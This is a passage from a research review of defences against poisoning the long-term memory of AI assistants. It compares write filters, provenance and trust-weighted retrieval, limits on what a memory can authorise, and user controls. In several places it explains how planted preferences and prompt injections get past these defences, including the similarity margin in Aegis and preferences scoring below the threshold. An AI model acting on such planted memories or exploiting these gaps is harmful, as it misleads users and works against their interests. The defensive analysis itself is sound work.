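The program saves the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$, its vulnerability score, is below 0.6. Under the scoring guide, an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, an instruction has a type score of 1 and a preference has 0.5. An instruction from an untrusted email therefore gets $V = 0.8$, and the program rejects it. A preference from the same email gets 0.4 and passes. In fact, no preference can fail this part of the test, because $V$ can't exceed 0.5. The Brand X claim would have to fail on usefulness or trust instead. (This follows from the formula; the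 researchers did not test planted tastes separately.)

The second level still let in most attacks. At the third level, one model applies a seven-item checklist that includes potential for harm, source and contradiction with other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the hostile text has manipulated the first. This level let in an average of 15% of the attacks on three of the models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest.

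AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval, dropping any that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Combined with the strictest write policy, this screening cut the average attack success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama.

To measure how much the defences impaired normal use, Torres and colleagues gave the assistants a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier plans, and then set them questions and tasks. With the memory system A-MEM, the screen or the strictest policy lowered the score for matching the correct answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. Llama's score fell further because it blocked many legitimate memories. The test measures how well an assistant remembers meetings and contacts, so it may miss a loss of personal preferences.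 The researchers chose the formula's weights by intuition and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

### Storing whose preference it is

An assistant that records the source of each memory entry (its provenance) can treat a web page's claim differently from the user's own statement. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a provenance score cut the rate at which poisoned entries spread between agents from over 60% to about 3%. Part of the score depends on how much an entry reads like an instruction, so a poisoned entry worded as a plain remark about drinks might get past it more often.

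The assistant needs a separate field for the person who holds a preference, because provenance doesn't identify that person, and it must use this field when it retrieves the entry. *Jev-Mem* (2026) does part of this. It prompts a model to judge whether an observation expresses a participant's own preference, and instructs it not to count another person's unattributed preference. However, the system stores the observation either way.

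Adding a field that names who holds each preference could preserve more useful information than a rule that discards everything about other people. The assistant could keep a note that the user's sister is vegetarian, use it when planning a family dinner and ignore it when ordering the user's lunch. This would depend on the assistant filling in the right name, which the memory systems failed to do in Bu and colleagues' tests.

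An entry can also carry limits on when it applies. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of an oat milk order that the user meant for one delivery only. The memory keeps the exact quantity, but that quantity doesn't influence later orders. The memory can also mark a liking for spicy food as retracted, so that this preference no longer affects the choice of restaurant.

### Retrieving less from untrusted sources

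A memory system can use provenance to rank entries when it retrieves them. *Utility Under Attack* tests this in Aegis, an open-source memory layer, after finding that Aegis's write filter stopped none of 360 plainly worded false statements. The same filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections, so it was not weak overall.

Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks each memory $m$ by its similarity to the question $q$ and the trust score of its source, $\tau$:

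$$\text{score}(m) = w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m) + w_t\,\tau(m)$$

This defence ranks memories partly by similarity and partly by trust, giving the user's conversations a trust score of 0.7 and untrusted sources 0. An untrusted memory can still outrank a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the default weights of $w_t = 0.15$ for trust and $w_s = 0.60$ for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The false statements reused the wording of likely questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, well above the margin. The attack cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%, and the default ranking raised it only to 31.7%.

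Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%. They also shut out untrusted sources almost completely. In a test without any attack, where the true answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. An assistant with this ranking might never recall that an airline had confirmed a vegetarian meal by email.

*Utility Under Attack* suggests limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, but does not test the idea. Such a limit would stop an attacker from filling all the places and would leave room for the airline's email, but it would also leave room for the Brand X entry.

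*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) adds age to the trust calculation, so entries lose trust over time. This helps clear out old poisoned entries, but an allergy the user mentioned once last year would also lose trust, while a newly planted preference would not yet have lost any.

### Limiting what a memory can authorise

Another approach lets false entries into memory but restricts what they can make the assistant do. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes one such system, TMA-NM. When the assistant writes an entry, TMA-NM sets the entry's authority according to the channel it came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can lead to actions, while entries from outside content can't. If the assistant summarises a web page, the summary has no more authority than the page.

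Before the agent makes a payment, changes a setting or sends data, TMA-NM checks whether an untrusted memory supplied a crucial detail, such as the recipient. If so, the action goes ahead only when two independent trusted sources confirm that detail or the user approves the action. The approval works once and covers only that exact action, so an attacker can't change the recipient afterwards.

Louck proved the rule safe in a small formal model by checking all 3,270 states the model could reach. The proof assumes that the system labels every channel correctly. In tests on eight models, an undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised their source, for example through a summary. With TMA-NM, none of these attacks succeeded, but with 192 runs of each kind, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%.

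Every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed went ahead. In a separate test, removing the ways to gain approval lowered the agent's usefulness from 96% to 77%. The main drawback is that the user must approve any legitimate action that depends on an unconfirmed outside source. That is sensible when an email gives new bank details for a supplier, but the tests don't show how often the user would have to give approval in an ordinary week.

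TMA-NM does not stop a planted memory from biasing an answer. Brand X could still appear on the shopping list, although an agent that also placed the order should have to ask first. TMA-NM would also give text that the user pastes the user's authority.

### What users can see and undo

Users could in principle catch what the automatic defences miss. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory, and that they can view, change or delete individual memories. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory*, a vendor's guide from September 2026, says that ChatGPT rarely confirms a save. Both may be right, because OpenAI's statement is about saved memories, while ChatGPT also gathers details from past chats in the background.

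OpenAI's measure of how well ChatGPT follows its users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. An assistant that gets better at following the true preferences in its memory will probably get better at following planted ones too.

Turning off saved memory does not delete anything ChatGPT has already saved, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*. But OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says that turning off the use of chat history schedules the details drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

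Copilot users can delete saved memories one at a time or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises people to remove entries they don't remember creating, and to consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a questionable link. Clearing it removes the poisoned entries but also the accurate ones. Gemini's new summary, with its history of changes, may help users find the day a strange entry appeared.

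An assistant could ask for confirmation before every save. In the sample of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates, about 20 were automatic for every one that a user requested, so users would have to answer many questions. Asking only when a claim is doubtful, as CAPTURE does, would be less tiresome. Among the AI companion users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up*, one wanted the AI to ask before using a memory, while others preferred to inspect the memories and correct or delete them.

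There is little evidence that people would find a planted entry. Microsoft says that users may not realise anything is wrong, or know how to check or fix it, but gives no measurements. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, language models playing the users left most wrong details uncorrected. None of these studies put a false preference into the assistant memories of real users and counted how many noticed and deleted it.
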